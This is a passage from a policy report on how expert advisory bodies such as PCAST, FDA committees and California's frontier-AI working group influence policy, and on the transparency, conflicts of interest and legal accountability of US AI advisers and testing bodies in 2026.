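The Microsoft inquiry is good evidence that publishing findings is valuable. The board had no subpoena power and nobody had to answer it, but its detailed public report gave customers and lawmakers questions that Microsoft could not easily avoid. The same findings in a confidential memo would probably have had much less effect. The EU's panel is weak on publication. The Commission could strengthen it with little effort by publishing a short summary of each alert, along with its reasons for acting or closing the case.

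A duty to reply also costs little, and officials need not follow the advice. The power to compel evidence is more expensive and contentious, but an AI board would need it more than the cyber board did, because developers often hold the only records. Only Congress could give an American board this power. A statute would also protect the board from the cyber board's fate, though not from all political pressure. Trump removed one of the NTSB's members in 2025, and the other four continued the investigation of the Washington collision.

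Lawmakers should choose the trigger more carefully than they usually do, because officials may not want an inquiry into an incident that embarrasses them or a favoured company. The federal guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident broadly, and a law could start from that definition and require an investigation whenever such an incident affects an outside organisation. That would have covered the Hugging Face breach and probably the false police tip, but not the jailbreak of Fable 5, so Congress would need a second trigger for when the government itself restricts a model.

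## How much advice changes policy

Advice influences policy when officials do something they would not have done without it, or do it sooner or in a different form. Measuring influence therefore means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the advice, which nobody can observe. Adoption is much easier to measure because anyone can count how many of a report's recommendations appear in a later law.

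Counting the recommendations that officials adopt can overstate or understate an advisory body's influence. Officials usually pick their advisers and write the questions, so they may get back a policy they had already chosen. If a president persuades AI companies in September to hire auditors, and a council recommends auditors in December, the council's advice counts as adopted even though it changed nothing. A report that officials reject can still have influence if judges or legislators use it.

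Advice is more likely to have caused a policy change if officials previously held a different view, especially if an organised industry wanted them to keep it. It is less likely to have done so if others were making the same recommendation at the same time.

### Hearing aids

PCAST's 2015 report on hearing aids is a good test of how much advice changes policy because its recommendations were specific and the outcome is well documented. In a letter to President Obama, PCAST (2015) cited a survey in which a single hearing aid cost $2,363 on average. Six manufacturers held 98% of the world market. Most states let only licensed dispensers sell hearing aids, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, required buyers to have a medical evaluation or sign a waiver. The council thought adults with mild to moderate hearing loss should be able to buy a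 basic hearing aid as easily as reading glasses.

| What PCAST asked for in October 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The FDA should allow over-the-counter sale of basic hearing aids | Congress ordered this in August 2017; the FDA's rule took effect in October 2022 |
| The FDA should exempt these devices from its quality-system rules for manufacturers | The FDA refused and kept the rules |
| The FDA should withdraw a 2013 draft that restricted what makers of sound amplifiers could claim | The FDA replaced it with a new draft in October 2021 |
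| The FTC should make dispensers give customers their test results, for use with any seller | The FTC held a workshop in 2017; no such rule appears to have followed |

The main recommendation took almost seven years to become policy. In December 2016 the FDA stopped enforcing the medical evaluation requirement for adults, which most buyers already avoided by signing the waiver. The 2017 statute took from the report both the new category of device and the override of state restrictions on selling it. The statute gave the FDA until August 2020 to propose a rule, but the agency missed that deadline during the pandemic, according to Advisory Board (2021), a healthcare research firm. President Biden issued an executive order in July 2021, which Foley & Lardner explain only set a new timetable for the duty Congress had already imposed. The FDA published its proposal that October and received more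 than 1,000 comments. *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (FDA, 2022) set out the final rule.

PCAST probably made a difference, because it asked for something that neither the regulator nor the main companies wanted. Consumer groups and inventors had appealed to the FDA in 1993 and 2000 but won no significant change, and the agency's 2013 draft would have made its policy stricter. The manufacturers' trade association also opposed an over-the-counter category (Hearing Review, 2015).

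But a footnote in PCAST's letter mentions a much broader study of hearing care by the National Academies, with funding from the FDA and several other agencies. That study came out in 2016 and recommended nearly the same category of device. The government's hearing research institute, NIDCD, credits both reports in *FDA’s new category of hearing aids advances hearing health care* (2022), as do FTC staff in explaining their workshop. When an official presented the proposed rule to the public, the FDA cited the Academies' report as a source of its concern about regulatory barriers.

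PCAST probably made the change more likely and faster, but the Academies might have achieved it without the council. The FDA also does not seem to have simply deferred to its critics. It acted on over-the-counter sales after Congress ordered it to, but refused to give way on quality rules, which Congress had left open.

### Forensic science

In September 2016 the same council published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a review of the methods examiners use to match fingerprints, bullets, bite marks and other evidence to a source. PCAST wanted proof that each method was accurate, preferably from "black-box" studies, in which examiners judge samples whose source the researchers know, so that they can count the examiners' mistakes. The council found fingerprint comparison valid, though with a higher rate of false matches than jurors might expect. It found only one suitable study of firearms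 examination, and thought bite-mark comparison was far from valid.

In September 2016, the month PCAST's report came out, Attorney General Loretta Lynch announced that the Justice Department would not adopt the report's recommendations on admitting forensic evidence in court. The FBI and the National District Attorneys Association also criticised the report. In January 2021 the department published a longer rebuttal disputing the claim that only black-box studies of a particular design could establish a method's validity. The department had drafted limits on its examiners' testimony in June 2016, before the report, so even its own reforms are poor evidence of PCAST's influence.

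The report had more effect in court. Judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and defence lawyers could cite PCAST's findings without the department's consent. In September 2019 a District of Columbia judge discussed the report at length in *United States v. Tibbs* and let a firearms examiner testify only that the defendant's gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In June 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 in *Abruquah v. State* that an examiner should not have told jurors, without qualification, that bullets came from a particular gun.

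Many other judges have read the same report and still admitted the evidence. A federal judge in Chicago rejected a challenge to firearms testimony within weeks of the report's publication. The report's influence is also hard to separate from that of the National Research Council, which criticised the same methods in 2009, and from that of later studies of examiners' errors, which the Maryland court analysed closely.

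The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence began reconsidering expert testimony partly because of PCAST's work. An amendment took effect in December 2023, more than seven years after PCAST's report. In an accompanying note, the committee advised forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty, but it declined to write a separate rule for forensic evidence.

Counting only the recommendations the Justice Department adopted would have missed nearly all of this effect. It occurred because judges had to rule on the reliability of forensic methods regardless of the department's position. A PCAST report on AI could have a similar effect if a plaintiff used it to argue that a developer had ignored a well-known precaution.

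### FDA advisory committees

The best data on how often officials follow advice come from the FDA's advisory committees. These panels of outside experts, with some patient and industry representatives, discuss a drug or device in public and usually vote on it. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 FDA advisory committee meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency acted against the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the agency was more restrictive than its advisers. It disagreed more often when the committee was divided.

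Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the FDA had followed 262 (88%) of the 298 votes they could compare with its actions. When the FDA disagreed with a committee over a new drug, it was usually more permissive, the opposite of the earlier finding. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found a similar agreement rate of 85% across 88 meetings.

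The conflict over direction mostly disappears in Daval and colleagues' own counts of votes on new drugs, because the answer depends on when the comparison takes place:

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes compared | 215 | 207 |
| FDA agreed with the committee | 185 (86%) | 182 (88%) |
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 | 5 |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 | 20 |

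After one year, the FDA was more cautious than its advisory committees in 22 of 30 disagreements (73%), close to the figure Zhang and colleagues found. It later approved most of the drugs it had held back, along with some that the committees had opposed. Drugs approved after a negative vote took a median of 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. Companies often had new trial results by then, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean the FDA overruled its advisers. But the agency rarely asked the committee to review the new evidence.

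The committees backed 69% of the drugs in the one-year comparison and the FDA approved 63%, so they would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 86% of the time, but this does not show who influenced whom. The committees and the agency's staff read the same trial data, and both will favor a clearly effective drug.

Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may find its advisers convincing, that advisers may be good at predicting what the agency was going to do, or that the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. The last suspicion dates back to at least 1992, when the Institute of Medicine's *Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* quoted a call for the FDA to stop seeking recommendations "on matters that have already been decided".

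Lavertu and Weimer (2011), in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, come somewhat closer to measuring influence. Using data on drugs and devices from 1997 to 2006, they found that approval was more likely and faster when a larger share of committee votes was in favour. They tried to account for other factors, but the same pattern could appear if the agency ignored its committees and recognised strong evidence on its own.

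The rate of agreement also excludes decisions on which the FDA never asks for advice. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021, while agreement stayed roughly constant. In 2025, the head of the FDA's drug centre said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed" (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). The agency replied that it would keep deciding case by case whether to convene them (BioSpace, *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*). It held seven such meetings that year and went against the committee three times (BioSpace, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). Seven votes are too few to show a trend, but holding fewer meetings reduces the committees' influence whatever the rate of agreement.

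These figures are weak evidence of how much a presidential council such as PCAST changes policy. An FDA committee typically answers one question about one product, for an agency that must decide on that product anyway and has the legal power to do so. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of similar votes with the decisions that followed. PCAST sends broad recommendations to several agencies and Congress, and usually none of them has to make a decision. Officials can also adopt a broad recommendation in part, or in name only. Nobody appears to have calculated a comparable rate for PCAST, and one would be hard to interpret.

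### California's working group

California has the clearest example of expert advice on frontier AI leading to a law. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Newsom asked a group of experts to help the state find another approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment.

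The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. It did not endorse any bill. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Public information on safety practices and on testing before release | Large developers publish a safety framework; every frontier developer publishes a report when it releases a new model |
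| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for employees whose work covers critical safety risks |
| A system for reporting harmful events | Reports to Cal OES from developers and members of the public |
| Thresholds that the state can update and that do not rest on computing power alone | Thresholds for computing power and revenue, which a state department reviews every year |
| Independent assessment of risks, with legal protection for outside researchers | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators; no legal protection for researchers |
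| Information on how developers acquire training data | Nothing |

The timing suggests that the working group influenced SB 53. At the start of 2025, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added requirements for safety disclosures and incident reports in July, about three weeks after the group's final report, and said he was drawing on its recommendations.

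However, most of these ideas predated the group. SB 1047 already included published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the computing cluster. It also had stricter provisions, such as a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom vetoed the bill before the experts began work, and he chose the experts, including Li, who had publicly opposed it. In October 2024, a legislator who wanted the governor's signature could already have guessed much of the result.

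The group probably contributed most by making a disclosure law acceptable to people who had fought over the earlier bill. It gave Wiener a public list of measures that Newsom's own experts supported, which would have made a second veto awkward. The group therefore influenced the bill's chances more than its ideas. Its influence may also have reached New York, since that state's final law uses many of the same definitions.

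The working group's advice had less effect on outside assessment, where following it would have cost developers more. The group had argued at length that companies' own accounts of their safety were not enough, and the July version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits of large developers from 2030. Wiener removed this requirement before the final vote.

### The risk study that PCAST has to write

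On 15 October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a study of cybersecurity, the control of models, and biosecurity, which Gold lists together with "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses). The study offers an unusual chance to set tests of its influence on policy before the result is known.

The White House has not announced a separate deadline for the council, but the task force's report is due around 12 February 2027. In November, the White House said only that Trump had commissioned the study, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). PCAST had apparently published no draft or outline by early December.

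An earlier PCAST report on AI suggests that the timetable is tight. In an order of 30 October 2023, President Biden asked the council how AI could help research, and members approved their answer on 23 April 2024 (PCAST, *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2024). At the same pace, the new study would be ready around 9 April 2027, eight weeks after the task force's report is due.

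The 2024 report also gave advice that was easy to adopt. One of its main recommendations was that Congress fully fund the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing service for scientists, which the government was already piloting with donated resources. The report may have helped the case for more money, but the idea was not new to the administration that had asked for advice.

Officials have already taken positions on much of what the new study will cover. In a television interview on 12 October, three days before the task force commissioned the study, vice chair Scott Kupor suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. He also argued against broadly slowing AI development, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Officials familiar with the charter had said that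 the task force would rely mainly on industry to manage risk, Hindustan Times reported. By 12 November, Emil Michael was working on national standards for incident reports.

These positions provide a baseline for judging the study:

| Subject | Officials' position by early December 2026 | Evidence of influence | Evidence of ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | Discussing legal protection for infrastructure companies that report attacks | Officials extend the plan to developers whose models cause attacks, and adopt conditions that PCAST proposed | PCAST endorses protection for victims, and officials proceed as planned |
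| Biosecurity and dual-use applications | The Accord asks companies to monitor for biological threats; the June order's classified test covers only cyber capability | Agencies add biological capability to the government's test, using a method or threshold from the study | PCAST repeats the Accord's general promise |
| Model control and accountability | Voluntary incident reports, and auditors who report to company boards | Officials support a binding check before release, or publication of audit findings | PCAST recommends auditors, board committees and voluntary reports |

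The best evidence that advice changed policy would be a reversal on a question where officials have publicly taken a position. If the administration came to support mandatory testing before release and cited a finding from the study, PCAST would have a strong claim to have influenced that decision. Even then, the real cause could be a serious incident or pressure from Congress in the same months. Government access to audit reports would be weaker evidence, because Kupor had suggested something similar before the council started work.

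The study could still be useful if it agrees with existing policy. Experts who examine a plan honestly may conclude that it is right, and their reasons can help it survive a change of officials. The study would look more like a ratification if it considered no alternatives, gave no evidence that could have counted against the plan, and appeared after officials had acted. For example, if it comes out after the Accord's January deadline for minimum standards and recommends the same standards, it cannot be credited with them.

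Private influence would complicate this test. David Sacks leads the study and takes part in the task force, so officials could hear PCAST's ideas months before the public does. A plan released before PCAST's report might therefore have started with PCAST. Officials could also tell PCAST which recommendations they would welcome. PCAST could make either kind of influence easier to detect by publishing a dated outline now and later releasing its drafts and any comments from the task force.

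The White House might also ignore the study. It could still matter through court cases, as the forensic report did, or through the Democratic committee chairs who take over in January. A seven-year delay would be much more damaging here than it was for hearing aids, because the models PCAST examines will probably be obsolete within a year or two.

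## Accountability of advisers

Advisers can influence policy without having to answer for the results. Their accountability depends on who can remove them, who can see their advice, and who can challenge it in court. One of these checks does not make up for the lack of another. For instance, the president can dismiss any member of PCAST, but that does not help a citizen who wants to read what the council told the president.

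| Body | Who can remove its members | Who can see its work | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST | The president | The public, under FACA, with exceptions | People who are refused access to meetings or records; nobody can challenge the advice itself |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Officials, unless the White House publishes something | Probably nobody, unless an outsider has a vote in the group |
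| CAISI | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House | Officials and the developer; others can request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | People whose FOIA requests fail |
| FTC | The president, in practice | The public sees rules, complaints and orders, with reasons | Companies subject to its rules, demands and orders |

Advisers and regulators no longer differ much in how easily they can be removed. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the text of the FTC Act allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Advisers and regulators differ more in what outsiders can see of their work and what outsiders can challenge in court.

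### What FACA requires

Congress passed FACA in 1972 because it thought that the government had too many advisory committees and that industries used some of them to lobby officials in private. The Act covers a group that the president or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice, if at least one member is not a regular federal employee. Such a committee must:

- file a charter before it meets, stating its purpose, the official it advises, its expected cost and how often it will meet;
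- have a membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view, with safeguards against undue influence from special interests or the appointing official;
- announce its meetings in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead, and let the public attend and submit comments;
- keep detailed minutes and open them to the public along with its reports, drafts and working papers.

When a presidential committee publishes a report, the president must tell Congress within a year how the administration will act on the recommendations, or why it will not. According to the Federal Register, PCAST's founding order assigns the president's other FACA duties to the energy secretary but leaves this one with the president. The duty applies only to public reports, so the president would not have to respond to a confidential one.

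The other rules have exceptions too. Officials may close all or part of a meeting to discuss, for example, classified information or trade secrets. PCAST has announced a partly closed meeting, according to a notice reproduced in Bureauify's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Meeting*. Subcommittees can usually meet in private if they report to the full committee, and members can draft papers together without announcing it. PCAST could therefore do most of its AI risk study in private, but the full council would normally have to discuss the result in public.

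The Act exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, as well as committees of the CIA and the Federal Reserve. The director of national intelligence can also exempt that office's committees on national security grounds.

### How groups escape the Act

In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court limited FACA's reach over private groups. For decades the Justice Department had sent the names of potential federal judges to an American Bar Association committee, which rated them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sought access to the committee's meetings and records. The majority held that the Act did not cover the committee. The Act applies to committees that the government uses, and the department plainly used this one in the everyday sense, but Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress could not have meant the word so literally.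 The Act would then cover almost any organisation whose views a president requested, including the president's political party. Three other justices thought that the Act did cover the committee, but that applying it would unconstitutionally interfere with the president's power to nominate judges.

The decision lets AI companies advise officials in private in many cases. If the six signatories of the White House Accord drafted common standards on their own initiative and the Super Intelligence Force adopted them, FACA would probably not apply. It might apply if officials chose the companies, called the meetings and asked for joint recommendations.

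In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a doctors' association argued that President Clinton's task force on health care reform was subject to FACA because its chair, Hillary Clinton, held no government post. The other members were cabinet secretaries and White House officials. The D.C. Circuit disagreed with the association, because it regarded the First Lady as the equivalent of a federal official for this purpose. It was less sure about the task force's working groups, which included temporary employees and consultants, and sent that question back to the lower court. The task force had disbanded about three weeks before the ruling, so a victory for the association would have come too late to open its meetings.

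In 2005 the same court widened the exemption in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. The plaintiffs alleged that industry lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were in effect members. The full court held that a group still counts as consisting wholly of officials unless the president has given an outsider a vote, or a veto if the group decides by consensus. An outsider can therefore attend every meeting and strongly influence the group's advice without bringing the group under FACA.

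### The task force and the public record

FACA probably does not cover the Super Intelligence Force under the 2005 test. The task force's known members are officials, and Hindustan Times describes Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks as external participants. FACA would probably apply if either had a vote, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they do because the public knows the task force's charter mainly through press reports.

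FOIA is not much help either. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that a White House deregulation task force of senior officials was not an agency under FOIA because it had no substantial authority independent of the president. A journalist could ask the FTC or the Pentagon for papers that their officials received from the Super Intelligence Force, though both could withhold internal deliberations. White House records generally open to requests five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump's current term is January 2034. A president can restrict confidential advice for 12 years, which would be until January 2041.

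Until then, the public depends largely on what the White House chooses to release. For example, CNA's account of the task force's meeting on 12 November was based on a spokesperson's statement.

### PCAST has not met in public

PCAST has clearer duties, and earlier councils followed them. The Department of Energy's notice *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) announced an open virtual meeting that July. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) cover a livestreamed session in November 2024 and record a member's resignation.

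The present council does not appear to have met in public since Trump named its first members in March 2026. The White House promised details of a first meeting "in the near future", according to RTTNews' *David Sacks And Michael Kratsios Named Co-chairs Of PCAST* (2026). R&D World reported that the first recommendations were due within 90 days, or by about the end of June, but none seem to have appeared. The founding order sets no such deadline.

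The council came close to meeting in November. AIP's science policy newsletter *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026) reported that a first meeting was coming. The White House had called it off by 6 November, according to Rowe's *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (2026), which described this as a delay and noted that Democrats had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. The timing suggests officials did not want a public gathering of technology executives that week, but they may have had another reason. By early December the White House had apparently not announced a new date.

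The founding order says that the council "shall meet regularly", but also that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. FACA mostly regulates how committees meet and does not let outsiders demand a meeting. An idle council is therefore harder to challenge than one that meets in secret. The Energy Department, which supports PCAST, does not leave all its advisory panels idle. In March 2026 it announced an open meeting of another panel in *Office of Science Advisory Committee* (2026).

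PCAST will probably have to decide whether to approve its AI risk study in public. The task force's report is due around 12 February 2027, so PCAST would normally have to announce a meeting by 28 January to approve the study before then. Sacks, who leads the study, could instead give a draft directly to the task force. A plaintiff could then argue that the members who wrote it had become a separate advisory committee, with no charter and no public notice.

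### Enforcing FACA in court

FACA does not itself give anyone a right to sue. Plaintiffs usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover the president's own actions. In a case about PCAST, the obvious defendant would be the energy secretary. Someone who asked for the council's minutes and did not get them would have a fairly strong claim. A claim that the council is unbalanced would be much harder to win, because the president chose the members and courts disagree about whether they can judge balance.

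Legal challenges under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) can succeed. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that a policing commission ordered by President Trump had violated the act. Its members all came from law enforcement, and it had not followed the rules on open meetings. The Justice Department could publish the commission's report only with a notice about the violation.

A similar dispute began in autumn 2026 over Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on the future of warfare. Its directors are Elon Musk, the defence contractor Palmer Luckey and the politician Newt Gingrich. According to *Lawsuit Says Pentagon's Warfare Panel Lacks Transparency*, most of the other 19 participants have financial ties to the defence industry or are political allies of the administration. According to the complaint, Musk's SpaceX has about $8 billion in defence contracts and Luckey's Anduril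 has about $25 billion. The complaint alleges that the Pentagon published no notice of the panel in the Federal Register and ignored the rule on balanced membership. The plaintiffs want a judge to end the project, according to Law360's *Nonprofits Say Pentagon Group Flouts Transparency Law*. A ruling on the panel's balance could encourage a challenge to PCAST, whose membership is open to much the same criticism.

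### What the council's members stand to gain

R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) describes the financial interests of each of the first members of PCAST. These interests are large and varied.

| Members | Financial interest | How the AI risk study could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Lisa Su | Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips; nearly 90% of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue last year came from data centres and AI | Slower AI development would reduce demand for chips |
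| Larry Ellison, Safra Catz | Oracle has an infrastructure deal with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years | Limits on OpenAI could reduce Oracle's income |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Sergey Brin | Meta and Google develop frontier models | Both companies would have to meet any new standard |
| Marc Andreessen | His firm has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI | Audits or legal liability could lower the value of these holdings |
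| Jacob DeWitte, Bob Mumgaard | Their nuclear energy companies expect to benefit from demand for electricity from data centres | Fewer data centres would need less power |

*Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) notes that Trump left Sam Altman and Elon Musk off the council. Even so, the two members from Oracle and Andreessen have a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, and Google has invested billions in Anthropic. Members may compete with the two absent developers and still profit from their success. Nearly all members have an interest in the rapid growth of AI. For a study of risk, that is a more serious bias than rivalry between companies, because members with competing interests can check each other's claims about a rival but may all dislike slowing down.

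Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told C&EN that nearly every member of the council has a direct financial stake in the policies it will advise on. R&D World reports that Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and that Google is fighting several federal competition cases. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, takes a similar view to Jones in *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026).

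Garisto (2026), in *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the council's co-chair, said it "unites America's brightest minds". Sacks likewise praised the members' accomplishments. A fuller defence would be that people in industry know the most about frontier AI. Companies own the largest computing clusters and train the strongest models, and a council of professors might give advice that nobody could carry out.

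The defence is sound up to a point, but the people in industry who know how models fail are mostly the researchers who train and test them. It therefore supports a different council from the one Trump has appointed. Taylor observed that earlier presidents tended to appoint companies' research heads and chief technology officers. Those people also have salaries and shares to protect, but they would bring technical knowledge that an investor or a chief executive often lacks. Trump still has up to nine seats to fill under the order's limit of 24, which includes the two co-chairs. He could appoint scientists to some of them without removing anyone.

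### Ethics rules for part-time advisers

Outside experts on federal committees often serve as special government employees, a part-time category limited to 130 days of work a year. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars them from working on a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or their employer's. A policy for the whole economy is not a particular matter, but a policy aimed at one small industry generally is.

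If PCAST discussed whether to recommend compulsory outside audits for frontier developers, the recommendation would probably count as a particular matter, because it would affect only a few companies. Federal ethics regulations let a committee member who works for one of those companies take part, provided the recommendation would affect that company no differently from its competitors. This exemption does not cover shares, so Zuckerberg could take part despite his position at Meta but would need a waiver for his large holding of Meta shares.

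Waivers for committee members are not especially hard to justify, since the appointing official only has to certify in writing that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone can request a copy of the waiver, but members' financial disclosures normally stay confidential. The government can also appoint someone to represent an industry. Representatives speak openly for the industry's interests and are exempt from most of these rules. PCAST's order refers to "distinguished individuals and representatives", which leaves it unclear whether its members have this status.

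### Sacks's waivers and present role

Sacks was the president's adviser on AI and crypto while remaining a partner in his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him a conflict-of-interest waiver for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI that June. Because he was not then on an advisory committee, the White House had to meet a stricter test, finding that his interests were not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of his work.

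The Revolving Door Project says that he sold $200 million in crypto-related holdings but still had many investments in the industries he advised on. Each may have been small relative to his total wealth, but together they gave him a good deal to gain from light regulation of AI, the policy he favoured. He may well have favoured it without them, and he has denied using the job for profit.

The group also questions how long he stayed. It counted 292 business days before he said he had used up his 130 days. That is possible for someone who works about every other day, and the limit applies to each 365-day period separately. But special government employees largely keep their own count, so outsiders have no good way to check it.

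Sacks's current status is less clear than his previous one. He leads PCAST's study and takes part in the task force that requested it, so he will help both give and receive the council's advice. A waiver covers the duties described in it, and a new position would normally require a new waiver. It is unclear whether he has one, or even whether the White House still treats him as a government employee. If the White House released a one-page statement of his status and any waiver, critics could base their arguments on accurate information.

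### The independence of CAISI

CAISI is supposed to be the government's own source of technical evidence about frontier models, so it could act as a check on a council of executives. In November, AP described informal reporting to the White House, which followed several months of growing White House control.

1. In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after a few days in the job. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre, according to Reuters.
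2. In May the White House told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.
3. In June Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's executive order on frontier AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
4. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

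The halt in June was supposed to be temporary, but AP found that the centre was still not publishing its research five months later.

A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. In June a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the entire administration was "working closely together". The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISI. It replied that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned PCAST's report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

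A reasonable argument for a direct line to the White House is that if the president's staff openly ran the centre, voters and Congress would know whom to blame for a bad test or a buried result. Informal reporting obscures who is to blame, because the Commerce Department remains formally responsible while someone else gives instructions. CAISI also appears to have had no statute protecting it from such instructions, so its independence rested mostly on custom.

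Kratsios now has a role in both sources of advice, since he co-chairs PCAST and helps to manage CAISI. If PCAST's study reached a reassuring conclusion about model control and CAISI's tests contradicted it, the public might never learn of the disagreement. AP points out that car safety works differently, with government researchers crashing cars, publishing the data and setting national standards.

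Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told AP that officials increasingly treat model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection and civil rights. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a test shows how to attack a power grid. But CAISI used to publish assessments under the same constraint, so a complete halt to publication needs a better explanation than officials have given.

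### The secret testing framework

The administration also keeps its rules for testing models secret. It finished the voluntary framework under Trump's June order by the beginning of August. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model and found the process "productive", but another developer could skip the review without disclosing that it had done so.

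On 1 September the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington to obtain the framework, calling it a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The suit seeks to enforce an earlier request for information (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It names the Commerce and Treasury departments, Kratsios's science office and Cairncross's cyber office. The group wants to know who takes part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. It asked for the unclassified records by 30 September, but the framework does not appear to have become public since.

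The White House argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that some tests may be classified. A spokesperson added that the government would not publicise information simply because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

The argument for secrecy is good for the test questions, because a developer that had them could train a model to pass, and an attacker might learn which methods work. It is much weaker for the procedure, such as which official decides that a model is too dangerous and how a company can respond. The European Commission published its procedure for evaluating models in July without publishing the tests. FOIA also gives the plaintiffs a decent case for disclosing the procedure. Agencies can withhold classified material, trade secrets and internal deliberations, but courts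 have long held that agencies cannot use the exemption for deliberations to hide rules they actually apply.

### What Congress can do

On 19 February 2026, before PCAST had any members, 25 House Democrats wrote to Kratsios and Sacks that they could find no recent public record of the council's work or membership. According to their letter (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026), the newest PCAST material on the science office's website dated from 2021. They asked for a list of members, a schedule of meetings and an account of any achievements.

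The White House announced the first 13 members about five weeks later, which supplied part of the list. The letter may have sped up the announcement, but no public evidence shows that it did. It is unclear whether Kratsios or Sacks ever replied. The request for a meeting schedule was still fair in December.

Five Democratic senators sent a more searching letter on 3 August to six officials, including Lutnick, Kratsios and Susie Wiles. They complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models and warned that customers might turn to Chinese ones (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days to nine questions, including what standards the government uses to restrict a model, how a company can rebut the evidence against it, and whether independent experts can help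 design the tests.

The senators' seventh question bears most directly on advisers. They asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer to change a model, "formally or informally", including when they mention export controls as the alternative. They also asked how officials record such demands under public records laws (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). A full answer would have covered the request to delay GPT-5.6 and the terms on which Fable 5 returned. It is unclear whether the senators received one. The framework was still confidential when CBS News reported on it in September, so any answer they did receive had not made it public.

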